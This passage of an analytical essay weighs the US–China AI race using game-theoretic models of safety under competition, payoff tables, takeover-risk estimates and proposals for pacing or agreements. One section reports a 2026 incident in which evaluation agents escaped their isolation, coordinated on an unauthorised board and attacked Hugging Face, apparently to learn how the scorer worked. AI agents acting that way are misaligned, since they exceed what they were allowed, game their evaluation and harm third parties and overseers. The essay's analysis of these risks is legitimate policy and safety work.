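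That example assumes that a Chinese victory is always decisive and always as bad as extinction. With the illustration's figures of 40% and 50 points instead, the benefit of preventing one falls from 20 points to four. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would leave two points of that risk (0.20 × 0.10), so building first would add eight points of risk, twice the benefit. If the chance were 30%, holding back would leave six points and building first would add four, roughly equal to the benefit. The claim that China would build AI less safely can therefore matter as much as any claim about its form of government.

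### How competition reduces safety

The balance takes the added risk as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models where it might come from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

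A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

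*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the maximum falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

The table shows the overall risk of disaster, in per cent, for two teams when μ is 1. The values follow from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge.

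| Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 62 | 56 |
| 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |

These percentages depend on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Nobody knows its value for AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The pattern is more useful: risk rises with enmity in every column, and it is lowest when the teams know nothing, because a team that can't tell where it stands doesn't know whether a gamble would help. This weakens the case for the two countries inspecting each other's projects, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

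More competitors usually increase the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the risk is zero with two teams but 60% with five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could reach the frontier today, but several American companies are already there, and they are closer to one another than to China. Beating China would leave the competition among them in place, though that competition may be less dangerous, since Amodei presumably considers a win by OpenAI less bad than extinction.

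The model has only one round, so no team can learn from a minor accident or slow down after a warning. It also assumes that any disaster is total and that precautions always slow a team down, though some safety measures do so very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American AI bills centre on a few requirements, such as making the biggest companies disclose what they forbid their models to do.

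### What the lock-in argument does to enmity

Enmity is largely a belief about what happens if the other side wins, so it can be estimated from the same inputs as the balance. If there is a 40% chance that being first is decisive and a 50-percentage-point difference in the chance of lock-in, enmity is about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A leader 0.2 ahead could then be completely safe.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that being first is certain to be decisive and that only the other side would use that position to lock in a bad order. Enmity rises to 1, and the same leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. Even if the lock-in argument is true, people who act on it can reduce safety in this way.

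In the calculation above, the follower's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits how safely the leader can build AI. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if American and Chinese enmity differ, how safely the United States can build AI depends mainly on how much China fears an American victory. Talk of an "eternal 1991" does harm by raising that fear, even if it makes no American official more reckless.

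Lowering that fear doesn't necessarily mean giving up the lead. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some of these measures would conflict with the export controls, which Beijing already regards as hostile.

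Enmity could also exceed 1, if a government would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a related case, the "suicide region", in which the race continues no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

### When winning is also losing

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark says the entente strategy is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks this because researchers are closer to building general intelligence than to controlling it. Much of the work that companies call alignment, he argues, trains models to avoid bad statements rather than bad goals. He also rejects the idea that a company might have a secret plan for control. A company with such a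 plan would have good reason to publish it, because it would be far better off if a rival that won the race had the plan too.

Tegmark puts the chance of keeping control of AI so low that racing has almost no benefit. His conclusion follows if he is right about that chance. If the chance of losing control were 10%, the race would be an ordinary one with a serious risk of accident, and proponents could still defend it. His argument about secret plans is weaker than it looks, because a company might have a partial method of control that also improves its products, and might expect to win the race.

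One reader commenting on the essay says the central question is whether loss of control is more likely, or more dangerous, than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody intervenes. Amodei may not hold these views, but they show how a reasonable person could favour racing. If racing lowered the chance of permanent authoritarianism by 30 percentage points, it would be worth a 25% risk of losing control, assuming the two outcomes were equally bad. The evidence on decisive advantage and on the survival of dictatorships gives little support to figures as high as 50 to 75%.

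Katzke and Futerman criticise racing without assuming that control will fail. They think the rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also provoke rivals, concentrate power at home and leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control.

In the illustration, raising the chance that being first is decisive from 40% to 80% would double the break-even risk from four points to eight. But if such power also raised the chance of a bad order under a democratic winner from 20% to 40%, the break-even risk would be 0.20 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. That is only slightly above the original four points, while the risks of misalignment and war would have grown.

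A proponent can dispute how closely danger is tied to speed. A leader might pull ahead gradually, through years of compounding growth. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would then foresee the outcome and act early, and that the technology would spread across borders. The proponent can also argue that AI systems might take over much of the research on control, which would then speed up along with everything else. Katzke and Futerman are right that the dangers grow with the prize, but they don't show that the dangers always grow faster.

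### Whether it is rational to hold back

Even a state that would prefer no race might feel forced to join one. The table compares three sets of payoffs for a single state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first to represent the view they oppose and the second their own. Only the order within each column matters much.

| Outcome | Racing view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
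|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because racing adds several dangers. Solving alignment would remove only one of them, leaving the risks of a preventive war, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines under competitive pressure. They also lower the payoff from racing alone, because a single leader may not gain a decisive advantage.

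They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is true only in the narrow sense that racing is not better in every case. In their column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose China had a 60% chance of holding back if the United States did, but only a 20% chance if the United States raced. Restraint would then have an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and racing 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If American behaviour did not affect China's choice, racing would have the higher expected value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

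Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make restraint much easier to justify. On their numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one in two. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect.

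Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, let the danger, the winner's advantage and the gap between two states vary separately. Each state either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

- Both states pause, because each fears losing control more than losing the race.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
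- Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. This seems to contradict Katzke and Futerman, who think a larger advantage is a stronger reason to cooperate. They differ because Roussel and colleagues raise the advantage while holding the harm from losing control fixed, whereas Katzke and Futerman think the two rise together. If they do, a larger advantage makes cooperation more valuable and cheating more tempting.

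The paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Dung co-wrote it, and two other co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence until it is safe. The 15% risk comes from surveys that asked researchers how likely very bad outcomes are, and it doesn't measure how much racing adds. If the 15% figure were right, it would far exceed the four points in the illustration, but a real pause wouldn't remove all risk.

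### What a lead can buy

The best reply to these critics is Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time to work on safety. The formula Δ/*e* supports this argument, since safety rises with the lead.

Amodei makes this argument in his September essay. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities.

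Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to think he is right about the value of time. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer who is under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% if Anthropic led by three months, in a scenario he considers optimistic. He thinks a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would make the risk substantially lower. These are one person's judgements, but if the extra time cut the risk only to 10%, that reduction of ten percentage points would be more than twice what racing gains in the illustration.

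Getting that much time is difficult. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China, which is six or seven months by current measurements, and he hopes for a year or two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* suggests these figures may be closer than they look. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories closely. That doesn't mean the Americans could slow down for 13 months, though, because Chinese laboratories would keep what they have already learned.

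Greenblatt's lead is also one company's lead over all others, while the six or seven months is the United States' lead over China. If Anthropic stopped for six months and OpenAI didn't, OpenAI would build the next generation of models. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together. Amodei wants them to coordinate, but admits that some ways of doing so are legally difficult without government help.

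A lead also shrinks as a country uses it to work more carefully. A country that began seven months ahead and used six of them this way would be only one month ahead, perhaps just as its systems became most dangerous. In the model, that is when being careful would put it at the greatest risk of losing the race.

Extending a lead might not reduce the risk until the lead is very long. Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous rival can be one that is behind but still capable. If enmity is high, such a rival can win only by cutting corners, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. A rival that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that is level doesn't need to gamble. A six-month lead might leave China behind but still capable, which is the dangerous position.

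Katzke and Futerman raise a related problem. If the race is close enough that the rival expects to win, the rival has no need to attack, but the leader has no time to spare for safety. If the leader is far enough ahead to have that time, the rival can see that it is losing and has more reason for sabotage or war.

Amodei acknowledges a similar tension within the industry. In his November essay, he writes that the leading company has more power to pull others towards good safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Competitors have copied some of its practices, but they have also had to build faster to keep up.

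### The Hugging Face attack

The most relevant recent evidence on whether an American winner would control its AI comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

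The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

In his September essay, Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

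One incident isn't enough to assign a probability to misalignment when weighing it against lock-in. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than power, and OpenAI did contain them. The attack also doesn't show that racing with China was to blame, since OpenAI has many commercial reasons to hurry. But it makes a very low estimate of the misalignment risk hard to defend, because hundreds of copies failed together at a frontier laboratory, which took a week to find out. Similar but milder incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere suggest that the cause wasn't one company's carelessness.

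Because the incident did little damage, people could also learn from it, as Amodei did. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't allow for such learning. Competitors may become more careful as they approach the finish if early failures are visible and survivable, but they won't have that chance if they don't survive the first serious failure.

### Racing, pacing and agreement

How good racing looks depends on the alternative. The next table uses the illustration's figures of 40% and 50 points, along with an assumed increase in the chance that an autocracy comes first under each alternative.

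| Alternative to racing | Increase in the chance that an autocracy is first, in points | Break-even risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing within the lead | 3 | 0.6 |
| A verified agreement, with some risk of cheating | 10 | 2 |
| A long pause by democracies alone | 60 | 12 |

People who defend racing often compare it with a long pause by democracies alone. Their case is strongest against that alternative, because the follower would have both the time and the motive to overtake. However, few of the critics discussed here propose such a pause.

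Racing has much less benefit when the alternative is pacing within the lead. The leader then speeds up again before its rival catches up, so racing barely changes who is first. To be worthwhile, racing would have to add less than about half a percentage point of risk, and so small an increase is hard to believe after the Hugging Face attack. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer tests might not shrink it at all, because Chinese laboratories would also wait longer for new models to copy.

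But pacing works only if the leader knows how far ahead it is, which is hard to tell while the best models are unreleased. If a government overestimated its lead by six months, its pacing could turn into the unilateral pause it meant to avoid. Pacing may also provide too little time, and then only an agreement with China could provide more.

An agreement would have the largest effect on misalignment risk, since it could last for years and wouldn't end with the rival close behind. Even bitter rivals would gain from one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates Armstrong and colleagues' model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 1 and μ again at 1, that payoff is 1/6 each. If both took full precautions, it would rise to 1/2, although each would still regard the other's victory as a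 disaster.

The hard part is checking that both sides comply. Katzke and Futerman accept that inspectors could hardly tell military AI from civilian AI in general, but think a superintelligence project is different because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody's economy would depend on it yet. They admit this would change if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or needed much less compute. Recursive self-improvement makes their distinction harder to maintain, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers by day and run AI research at night.

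Tegmark proposes an agreement that begins without a treaty. Each country would freely develop what he calls tool AI, controllable systems that do specific jobs, such as finding drugs or driving cars. It would approve more general systems only when their makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety, as regulators already demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow. The proposal depends on both governments believing that general AI is uncontrollable. It also needs a workable distinction between tools and agents, which companies have been removing.

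Such rules have some basis in China. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, says AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. It is unclear whether that concern would lead Beijing to accept inspections. An agreement would also delay medical and economic benefits and would leave existing dictatorships in place with the AI they already have.

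A democracy could pursue both pacing and an agreement at first, slowing down within its lead while it negotiated and speeding up again if the talks failed. Its larger supply of compute would help it regain any lead it had lost, whereas a government that raced and lost control of its AI could not go back and negotiate.
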